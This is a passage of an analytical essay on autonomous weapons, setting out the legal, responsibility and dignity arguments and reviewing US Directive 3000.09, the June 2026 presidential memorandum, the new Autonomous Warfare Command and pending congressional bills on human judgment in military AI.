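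Arkin's comparison is fair, because anyone who rejects a weapon for its mistakes should be ready to say how many mistakes people make in the same job. But a lower error rate per attack doesn't guarantee fewer unlawful killings. Suppose soldiers kill someone unlawfully in 4 per cent of their attacks and robots in 2 per cent. If robots make attacking so easy that a commander orders 3,000 attacks instead of 1,000, unlawful killings rise from 40 to 60. Heyns makes a similar point about casualties in general.

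The governor also depends on the information it receives. It could block an attack near a hospital marked on its map, but it would probably have allowed the missile strike on the school in Minab if it had used the old record that listed the school as a military facility. Much of the difficulty in applying the law is in establishing facts about the target, which a set of constraints can't do.

Asaro objects to the comparison itself. In his view, the law defines whom soldiers may attack and also requires soldiers to think about the deaths an attack will cause. He argues that a program would not have done this thinking, even if it reached the same answers. His objection is serious, but it shifts the argument from whether a machine can judge distinction and proportionality to whether it should, which is a moral question much like the one about dignity.

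Opponents of autonomous weapons may be wise to shift to moral arguments, because arguments based on what software can't do weaken as it improves. The claim that machines cannot judge has already become less convincing. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known algorithm could draw insight from contradictory legal perspectives. Language models can now argue both sides of a legal question, and one reportedly drafts the legal justifications for US strikes, though this doesn't show that they can judge proportionality reliably in combat.

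### Judging an attack in advance

A more practical objection is that a human must judge, but need not judge each target separately. Commanders have always assessed proportionality before an attack, based on what they expect to happen. They could do the same for an autonomous weapon by limiting where it searches, for how long and for what type of target. The United Nations report says that a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, and contrasts it with one that must distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

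A judgement made in advance can go out of date. Suppose a commander finds that a road carries only military traffic, and there is a 5 per cent chance in each following hour that refugees will start to use it. After two hours the judgement has a 90 per cent chance of still being correct, but after 24 hours the chance is only 29 per cent. A short time limit therefore removes much of the risk to refugees, as does restricting the weapon to targets such as air-defence radars, which refugees don't carry.

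The commander also has to know how the weapon behaves, and retraining can change its behaviour. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that even small changes to the training data can significantly alter how a model behaves, and that a proper review can take longer than a company needs to develop the next version. The commander may therefore be relying on tests of an earlier version that behaved differently.

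The reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut had very loose limits. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that laws about human decisions fail to capture this kind of warfare, but a human did decide to have the drones attack everything in a chosen area. That decision can be judged under existing law by whether the people who launched the drones had good reason to believe that only enemy fighters were there.

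The legal argument supports tight limits on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't establish that a person must approve every engagement. The case for having a person decide at the time gets stronger the closer a weapon comes to hunting individuals among civilians, because a commander can usefully judge less in advance.

### The argument from responsibility

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, begins with an imagined war crime. An aircraft controlled by AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The software recognised the surrender and attacked anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would have been costly. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom a court should try, and argues as follows:

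1. A way of killing in war is permissible only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, because a weapon that makes its own choices may act in ways they neither intended nor could predict.
3. The commander cannot, because the commander did not control those choices.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

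Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine does wrong and no human can fairly take the blame. Sparrow thinks the gap matters because an army that kills without anyone answering for it treats its enemies "like vermin". He adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and that without prosecutions soldiers would have less reason to obey the law. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons for which this would be typical.

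Sparrow thinks programmers would be responsible for a weapon's mistakes if they had been negligent. But if they had warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, responsibility would pass to those who used it anyway. If the weapon learns from experience, he thinks blaming its programmers for what it does later would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

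An officer who orders an artillery barrage knows that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow accepts that a commander is responsible in the same way for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He denies this for a weapon that really chooses its targets, because the commander would then be blamed for the weapon's decision.

Sparrow argues that a machine cannot be meaningfully punished, because punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that other people can take seriously, and damaging a robot or docking its pay would not do that. If a robot could suffer like a person, it would be a moral person, and sending it into battle would no longer spare the army the loss of a soldier.

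Sparrow's argument is weakest where it relies on a machine that lies between a tool and a person, with choices independent enough to free the commander from blame but not enough for the machine to take the blame itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, rejects the argument and maintains that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Sparrow's best reply is the example of child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes choices that no adult fully controls, yet is too young to bear full responsibility for them.

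The example shows that such a middle ground exists, but not that nobody is responsible. Most people would blame the adult who gave the child the rifle. Although the adult did not choose the victims, they deliberately sent an armed child to a place with people in it and could foresee that some of them might die. A commander who launches an unpredictable weapon is in much the same position.

### Command, negligence and the state

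Existing law fills some of the gap. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, officers answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The United Nations report expresses doubt that commanders would understand a robot's programming well enough for the doctrine to apply. The doctrine also assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, which usually requires a guilty state of mind that a machine doesn't have. But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon is also an attacker, and has a personal duty to take precautions.

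Negligence covers more cases. Suppose a weapon's manual warns that it confuses farm machinery with launchers, and a commander sends it over farmland at harvest time. The commander is clearly to blame if it kills a tractor driver. If the developers saw the same fault in their tests and hid it, they are to blame. If everyone took proper care and the weapon still failed unforeseeably, there may be no one to blame, as when a well-maintained shell veers off course. Sparrow's conclusion follows only if most wrongful deaths from these weapons are of that last kind. However, war crimes usually require more than carelessness, so a negligent officer might face nothing worse than military discipline.

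A state can be liable for what its forces do even if no individual is guilty, and the United Nations report suggests relying more on state liability. It casts doubt on the other civil remedy, lawsuits against manufacturers, because victims would have to sue in a foreign country and often couldn't afford to. State liability could bring compensation, but it wouldn't give relatives the named person Sparrow has in mind. It also depends on the state admitting what happened. As the unpublished inquiry into the Minab strike suggests, requiring a human in the loop does not guarantee that anyone will answer for the result.

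Several philosophers would therefore assign responsibility before the weapon is used. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* would divide it among the members of the chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* proposes that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the weapons do. Sparrow had objected that it is unfair to punish officers for what they can't control. The objection is weaker if a general has volunteered, though the general's superiors may have made it difficult to refuse. Accepting responsibility would also give the general a strong reason to ask for better tests. Heyns adds the practical condition that the weapon should record what it does and someone should review every killing.

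Sparrow's argument also covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. In 2007 he wrote that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he sees an ethical case for autonomous targeting in specific settings. In an interview for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he doubted that the Russian drone used in Zaporizhzhia was fully autonomous. He still wants a ban on autonomous weapons, but there is no responsibility gap in Zaporizhzhia, because whoever programmed a drone to attack a petrol station in a city is responsible for the deaths.

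### The argument from dignity

Heyns also considers a weapon that complies with the law and saves lives overall. He argues that it would still be wrong to let it decide whom to kill, because machines "lack morality and mortality". The reasoning is roughly this:

1. Killing someone respects that person's dignity only if a human being has weighed their life before deciding to take it.
2. A machine cannot weigh a life, because it doesn't understand what it means to live or die.
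3. Letting a machine decide to kill therefore violates the dignity of the person killed, even if that person is an enemy soldier and the attack is otherwise lawful.

Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter," according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Asaro likewise wants a treaty requiring a human to make an informed and considered decision about the lives at stake in every use of force. Human Rights Watch says that algorithms "reduce people to data points". *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* urges supporters of a ban to put this argument first. One advantage is that better software would not resolve the objection.

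Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, mentions Birnbacher and Pop among the critics who doubt that dignity can support so strong an objection. A particularly awkward problem is that shells and cruise missiles don't weigh the value of a life either. Defenders of the argument can reply that the people who fire these weapons do the weighing, but so does a commander who launches an autonomous weapon. Heyns (2017) acknowledges that humans remain in the "wider decision-making loop" when such a weapon is used. It is hard to see why a judgement made in advance would be enough for a shell but not for an autonomous weapon.

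One possible difference is that the gunner chose the target and the drone's commander did not. This is true of a missile aimed at a particular headquarters, but much less true of a barrage on a square kilometre of woodland, where the gunners may not know how many people are among the trees or who they are. They have judged the attack as a whole, but nobody has considered any of the soldiers it kills individually. If dignity requires someone to consider each person before an attack kills them, much of ordinary warfare violates it.

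Heyns's wording suggests a better answer, since he complains that delegation rules out a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". The gunners can't see the people in the wood. But a drone hovering over one soldier could send a picture to a person, who might notice that the soldier is wounded or simply decide to let him go. On this reading, an army violates dignity when it gives up a chance to think about the person it attacks. The objection then doesn't apply to artillery or most missile defences. It is less clear whether it applies to a drone that has lost its radio link, because the army may have known in advance that the link would fail.

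This version could still require accepting more civilian deaths. Suppose attacks that people approve individually would kill 50 civilians by mistake in a campaign, and attacks by autonomous weapons would kill 10. Heyns treats dignity as an overriding consideration however well the machines perform, so he would have to choose the first campaign. The 40 additional victims would have had reason to prefer the second. A more moderate view would count the loss of deliberation as a serious wrong that saving enough lives can outweigh, but nobody has a convincing way to say how many lives are enough.

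*Crimes of Dispassion* contends that autonomous weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, because killing becomes an authorised routine and moral restraint wears away. This claim is partly about how soldiers behave, so evidence could support or undermine it. Soldiers might become less reluctant to kill if they only had to switch on a machine, but an analyst who approves a target every 20 seconds may already feel little reluctance.

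Because the argument is about killing people, it is strongest against weapons that select people as targets. It applies less to weapons that attack radars, although radar crews die too. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), posted on its law blog on 3 December, calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### A girl with goats and a mistaken order

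In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now writes about military technology, describes an encounter during the war in Afghanistan. His small team was watching from a mountainside near the Pakistani border when a girl of about five or six came out of a village with some goats. She walked slowly around the team, glancing at them. The soldiers later realised that a chirping they had heard was her radio, and that she had been reporting their position to Taliban fighters. The fighters soon arrived, and the team had to leave after a gunfight.

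Scharre believes that the law would have allowed the soldiers to shoot the girl, because she was taking part in the fighting. Her actions also met the three tests that Asaro summarises, since reporting the team's position was likely to harm the team, was an integral part of the attack that followed, and helped one side against the other. Some doubt remains, because the guidance also requires any force used in response to respect the other rules of war. But Scharre writes that when the team discussed afterwards what they should have done, nobody suggested shooting her.

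A machine's response would have depended on its instructions. A weapon that looked for rifles would have spared the girl without understanding anything about her. One that recognised the radio and applied the law exactly might have treated her as a lawful target. Arkin's governor only blocks forbidden actions, so it would not have made the weapon fire, but it might not have stopped it either. Programmers who had read Scharre's story would probably add a rule against attacking children, but the soldiers did not need one to spare her.

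Human judgement clearly helped here in the way Heyns describes in his report. He warns that machines built to meet the minimum standard may be unable to rise above it, as soldiers sometimes do out of compassion. But the story is little evidence of how often soldiers do so. Another team might have shot the girl, and soldiers who are free to show more mercy than the law demands can also show less.

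In the second case, human judgement failed. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, in August 2009. The platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio calls indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

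A machine given the same reports would probably have fired too, and sooner. The reports supported each other but may not have been independent, since snipers who know the enemy is near are more likely to see enemies. A machine with different information might have done better. If every Ranger had carried a beacon, a simple program could have blocked fire towards friendly troops. Ramos himself says software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

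He nevertheless opposes letting a machine decide in close combat on the ground, where he thinks it can't replace human judgement, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His story only partly supports that conclusion, because in it a trained and well-informed human made the wrong decision. It is better evidence for the argument from responsibility, because Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, which no machine could have done in any meaningful sense.

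Both cases suggest requiring both a person and a program to agree before anyone fires. A governor like Arkin's could catch some of a tired officer's mistakes, and the officer could still refuse to shoot a child whom the law might not protect. This loses some of the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive, and a false alarm from the program could stop soldiers from defending themselves. But a few seconds' delay would not obviously have been fatal to either Scharre's team or Ramos's platoon.

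### Software that only recommends

Most of these arguments were first made about robots that kill without approval, but some also apply to decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender. Asaro says this explicitly, arguing that a legitimate decision requires someone with enough time, training and information, who will be held accountable for it. A badly trained person who has to press a button for each target on a list "may be no better than an automaton". The legal argument therefore applies to decision support whenever the approval is too hurried or ill-informed to count as a judgement. Experiments on human review suggest that such approvals are a real risk but not inevitable.

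Sparrow extends the responsibility argument in a similar way. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. If the icon is wrong, it may be unfair to blame the pilot, who had no other way to see the aircraft. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in almost the same position. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, raise the same concern about battle-management software, which may supply unreliable intelligence by behaving in ways nobody programmed. They also describe a "moral buffer" between people and the harm done by autonomous weapons.

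Decision-support systems, which make recommendations for an officer to approve, may make it easier to blame the wrong person than autonomous weapons do. There is always an officer who clicked "approve", and that officer is easy to blame even if the real fault was a false entry in a database. When the weapon is autonomous, investigators have to look at the commander and the developers, because nobody else made a decision.

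The dignity argument applies less directly when a person makes the final decision to kill. If that person looks at the evidence and thinks about the individual, the argument gives no reason to object. But an analyst who approves a name from Lavender's list after checking only that the target is a man has hardly thought about the individual, who is as much a data point as a soldier whom a drone selects by itself. The objection to killing someone without thinking about them therefore applies to both cases, while the objection to a machine making the final choice applies only to autonomous weapons.

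### What the public accepts

Public opinion may have some legal weight. The Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of the law of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience", and according to the United Nations report, it prohibits weapons that conflict with them. Campaigners could therefore use evidence of widespread revulsion as part of a legal case against autonomous weapons.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence on public attitudes. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). In every country, they rated a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention as the least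 appropriate.

Participants also said how far they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The averages for four of the countries show how differently people responded to the principle and to the weapon:

| Country | AI finds supply routes in satellite images | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide on life and death |
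|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

The middle of the scale is 4, so Britain was the only one of the nine countries where people on average found the automatic system inappropriate. Yet in all four countries in the table, people on average agreed strongly with a principle that seems to forbid it. This may be partly because the question described a defensive system that destroys "enemy units", which many people may imagine as tanks or missiles. Jungherr and colleagues expect that a question about an offensive weapon would have drawn more principled opposition. The two averages also come from partly different groups. In Britain, 934 people gave an opinion on the principle, but only 767 rated the automatic system.

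General attitudes to AI predicted support better than views about killing did. For the automatic system, belief in AI's benefits to society predicted support about four times as strongly as principled opposition predicted rejection. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, possibly because they feared that other countries would use it first. Support based on general feelings about AI could change as people's chatbots get better or worse, even if nobody has thought further about the law or dignity.

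Even a stable majority would not settle the moral question. The arguments from responsibility and dignity concern what an army owes to the people it attacks, and voters at home can't waive those people's rights any more than they could vote to permit the killing of prisoners. A majority against these weapons also wouldn't prove Arkin wrong about how many lives they might save. The survey reached few of the people with the most direct experience, since Ipsos conducted no interviews in Ukraine, Russia, Israel or Iran. It finished interviewing on 2 March 2026, two days after the strike on Minab.

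## The United States rule of "appropriate levels of human judgment"

United States policy incorporates none of the moral objections to autonomous weapons and allows the armed forces to build and use them as long as commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon order issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. In June 2026 President Trump told officials to revise it again. The directive sets demanding tests for weapons, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It also does not cover software such as Maven, which recommends targets but isn't itself a weapon.

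### What the directive covers

The 2012 version of the directive described autonomous weapons as acting "without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), drops the word "human". This doesn't change the meaning, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

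A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise possible targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target, provided an operator decides which targets to engage. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A particular model of tank does not count as a group, so a drone sent against "the launchers on this road" is autonomous.

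The directive requires both kinds of weapon to allow appropriate levels of human judgment but never defines that phrase. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term", because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and every kind of war. The briefing adds that human judgment means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who picks a road, a two-hour period and a type of vehicle has arguably made all of those decisions.

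The directive therefore neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Pentagon officials have sometimes suggested otherwise. One told NOTUS in June 2026, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive defines weapons that attack without further human intervention and explains how officials can approve them. The official's statement is true only if the loop includes the decision to switch the weapon on, and in that sense almost every weapon has a human in the loop.

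### Tests, senior review and exemptions

The directive is much more specific about testing. A weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for instructions. Its controls must make clear to trained operators what the weapon will do and what they have to do themselves. Operators also have to learn the weapon's limits, including how an enemy might exploit them, which nobody taught the Patriot crews of 2003. When developers change the software, they must retest its safety features.

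The directive requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it gives no figure for what is acceptable. Officials could accept one wrong vehicle in every thousand attacked, or one in every ten.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before units receive them. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff make the first decision. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials check the test results, the legal review and the risk to people and objects that aren't targets.

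The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review:

| System | Status under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a truck that an officer selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Autonomous, exempt as local defence | No |
| Jammer that chooses which radars to disrupt | Autonomous, exempt as non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |
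| Sentry gun that shoots intruders by itself | Autonomous | Yes |
| Loitering munition that searches a road for launchers | Autonomous | Yes |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer | Outside the directive | No |

The exemption for local defence closely follows the argument from speed. It covers supervised weapons that intercept urgent or massed attacks and are meant to hit objects, not people. The limit to objects is sensible, but it depends on what the weapon is meant to hit. Patriot would qualify because it is meant to shoot down missiles, yet its two worst mistakes in 2003 killed the crews of friendly aircraft. An exempt weapon must still meet the testing rules, but no senior official has to confirm that it does.

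In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any official who takes part in it. The duty to test and the standard of human judgment still apply, but the service that wants the weapon then largely judges its own compliance.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must now tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver, report any change to the directive within 30 days, and submit a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any such weapons. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how strict the review is.

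### A ranking program and a loitering munition

Suppose a headquarters uses a program that ranks 300 possible targets and puts a building fourth. An officer looks at the entry for ten seconds and approves it. The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it doesn't require tests of the program against decoys or false records, new tests after a software update, a display of how old the data is, or a senior review. The law of war and the rules of engagement still bind the officer, but the directive doesn't govern whether ten seconds is enough time to review the target.

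The directive does apply to a missile that then strikes the building, and the missile's makers had to show that it hits what the operator selected. The missiles at Minab seem to have hit what was selected. The fault was apparently in the database record and the recommendation, neither of which the directive covers.

Whether the rule covers a piece of software also depends on where it is installed. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as alerting operators to targets and prioritising them. A program that ranks targets would therefore have to pass a missile launcher's tests if it were built into the launcher, but not if it ran on a laptop at headquarters.

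Now take the loitering munition from the first example, which hunts for launchers along a road. The directive would treat it as follows.

1. The munition is a weapon, and the commander has selected only a type of target, so it is autonomous.
2. It attacks instead of defending, and nobody supervises it, so it has no exemption.
3. Three officials check the design before development. They need to see that the munition will stay within its area and time limits, and that the design accounts for tankers and other vehicles that resemble launchers.
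4. Engineers test it under realistic conditions, including the countermeasures an enemy is likely to use.
5. Three officials review the results, the training and the law before any unit receives it.
6. A commander launches it. Nobody has to look at a truck before the munition destroys it.

If the developers later add fuel lorries to the system's targets, the officials must review it again. It is less clear whether they must if the developers only retrain the classifier on new pictures of launchers. The directive requires another review if the algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved version, and somebody has to decide whether they do. If the enemy changes camouflage every month, this question could come up a dozen times a year.

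The directive would require two senior reviews before the munition could destroy one truck, but none for a program that helps choose a thousand targets in a day. An officer's approval is supposed to make up for the missing reviews, but the directive does not require that the officer have the time or information to reject a wrong recommendation.

### From "any lawful use" to a new directive

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers agree to "any lawful use" of their models. American policy allows autonomous weapons, so a company that accepts this term gives up its say over whether its model controls one.

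Anthropic, whose Claude model was already in use with Maven, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards. These prevented the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of people in the United States. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against a prominent American technology firm.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gives the government's reasoning. It doesn't name Anthropic, but it directs agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year. The military concern is reasonable, because an unelected company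 could otherwise withdraw a model during a war.

There is also a good argument for letting suppliers set limits. The company that trained a model may know more than the military about how it fails, and a model that writes fluent falsehoods is a doubtful choice for selecting targets. But a limit in a contract is weak protection for the people a weapon might kill, because the company can give it up in the next negotiation. A rule meant to last has to come from the government or Congress.

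The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. It did not order officials to drop the standard of human judgment, and it criticised rivals for using AI with little regard for human oversight. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A strict reading would rule out a loitering munition with no radio link, which the 2023 directive allows. Under a looser reading, correcting the software between flights would be enough, and most autonomous weapons could qualify.

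Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona worried that the revision would be too hasty. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it fielded weapons sooner, shortened their testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

Later in June, the Pentagon was reported to have also revised its doctrine for choosing targets. The Russian outlet Life.ru (2026) attributes the story to Bloomberg, which had seen internal documents. According to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), humans initiate actions under the current rules, but the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The stated reasons are the speed of future wars and the progress of rivals. Sputnik is Russian state media and paraphrases the documents at second hand, so its exact wording deserves little weight. It also quotes a Joint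 Chiefs of Staff spokesperson confirming the revision and saying it followed years of study. If the account is right, the move would be from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, which Directive 3000.09 already permits.

The new directive was due by 3 September 2026. By early December there was still no public sign of it, so nobody outside the government can say whether it exists or what it changes. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the directive without publishing it. If the Pentagon did issue it, the defence committees should know, because of the 30-day rule.

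*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July that the existing definitions need tightening. A revision could settle some old questions, such as how large an "individual target" can be. If a whole petrol station counted as one target, a drone like the one sent to the station in Zaporizhzhia would escape senior review. The definitions also exclude targeting software, and CSIS has proposed ending that exclusion.

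### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new command for drones and robots on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is meant to bring the purchase of uncrewed systems closer to the units that use them, so that soldiers and engineers can adapt the systems quickly. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The new command needs a law, but according to the memo, the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass one.

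The directive currently requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to test the weapons they develop and arrange legal reviews. Other combatant commanders mainly have to use weapons as designed and approved. The new command would have "service-like authorities" and might develop weapons as well as use them, so a revised directive should cover it and state who is responsible for testing the weapons it develops.

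Its emphasis on speed will also put pressure on the review process. Engineers who change a drone's software every two weeks will have a strong incentive to describe each change as too small to need another review, even though twenty small changes could add up to a very different weapon.

### Four proposals in Congress

In June 2026 the Senate and House armed services committees added rules on military AI to their versions of the 2027 defence bill (S. 4784 and H.R. 8800). Senator Mark Kelly also introduced a separate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682), as did Senator Adam Schiff, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697).

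| Proposal | What it requires of a human | Does it reach decision support? | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill | "Appropriate" judgment and "ultimate human responsibility", with means to supervise and stop a weapon | Probably, at least for planning attacks | Sent to the full Senate, 15 June |
| House defence bill | Left to the Pentagon, which must revise its directive | Yes, explicitly | Sent to the full House, 15 June |
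| Kelly bill | The ability to understand, supervise and stop a system, where its design makes this appropriate | Yes, it covers any military AI capability | Referred to committee, 4 June |
| Schiff bill | A designated commander's "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | Only clearly when part of a weapon system | Referred to committee, 8 June |

None of these bills seems to have become law by the start of December. The Senate defence bill would create a command for robotic systems, but the memo of 30 November still treats legislation for it as uncertain. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse.

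The Senate committee's text would turn much of the directive into law, including the review process, so the Pentagon could no longer rewrite those parts alone. It would also require records of how a system selected its targets and a central register of failures and near misses. The text's scope is less clear. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, while NOTUS describes a ban on using AI to plan attacks. A ban on planning would cover systems like Maven. In either case, the bill leaves "appropriate" almost as undefined as the directive does.

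The text also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work as expected. Liang notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The office may not do much testing if it has to test more weapons with a third of the money.

The House text is vaguer about human judgment but clearer about which software it covers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the text would cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions on the use of force, including the choice of targets and weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said the many specialists on a conventional planning staff check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan. The House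 text would close the directive's largest gap, but the Pentagon would decide which rules to apply.

Kelly's bill supplied the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" and much of the Senate committee's text. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control when its automation fails. But Kelly's bill qualifies each of these requirements with "when appropriate given system design". A company could argue that supervision isn't appropriate for a drone designed without a radio, which would exempt the weapons that most need supervision.

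The bill does more to help the military learn from mistakes. The military would have to report cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. If AI wrongly selected a tanker, for example, a headquarters would have to record the error whether an officer refused the strike or a missile hit the tanker. Over time, these reports could show how often human review catches errors, which is rarely known in war. The bill would also require regular tests of how well operators identify targets without the software, and protect those who report that a system is unreliable.

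Schiff's bill is the strictest on weapons. It would prohibit an uncrewed weapon that has lost communications from selecting and engaging a target that no operator had chosen. This would still allow terminal guidance of the kind Ukraine uses, but it would stop a drone from searching for its own targets when jammed. The ability to keep operating in that situation is the best military argument for letting drones choose targets. The bill would also require senior review of an automatic defence system if its field of fire includes a densely populated area.

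The bill's rule on responsibility may achieve less than it appears to. The designated commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, and may answer for a whole "class of engagements". A general could therefore be accountable for a thousand strikes without having looked at any of them. Relatives of the dead would have a named person to hold responsible, which matters to Sparrow's argument, but nobody would necessarily have judged the individual target. Under the bill, testing "may", but need not, include whether operators have enough time to judge and to reject a recommendation.

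### Whether a flexible standard constrains anyone

The best argument for a flexible standard is that weapons differ widely. A ship's crew may have 11 seconds to decide whether to shoot at a missile, while planners may have months to review a bridge as a target. A law that required one minute of human review for each target would prevent the crew from firing in time and still require far too little review of the bridge.

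Technology also changes faster than legislation. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be outdated within six months. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, wants Congress to oversee targeting software but fears lawmakers will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves. Such delays could lead to more civilian deaths if the US government is right that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate.

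Critics reply that a standard this flexible excludes hardly anything. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. The reported test near Bakhmut is a hard case for the standard, because people had chosen the area and accepted that the drones would attack everything in it. An official who wanted to approve such a weapon could argue that this decision involved an appropriate level of judgment for a battlefield without civilians. If another official disagreed, the standard's wording would not settle the matter. Both officials would work for the department that wanted the weapon, and the public would probably never learn what they decided.

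The critics are right about the phrase, but less right about the directive as a whole. Its limits on time and area, tests against an adaptive enemy and repeated reviews are specific enough that a weapon can fail them. A new directive could therefore weaken protection considerably, for instance by shortening the tests or widening the exemptions, while keeping the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

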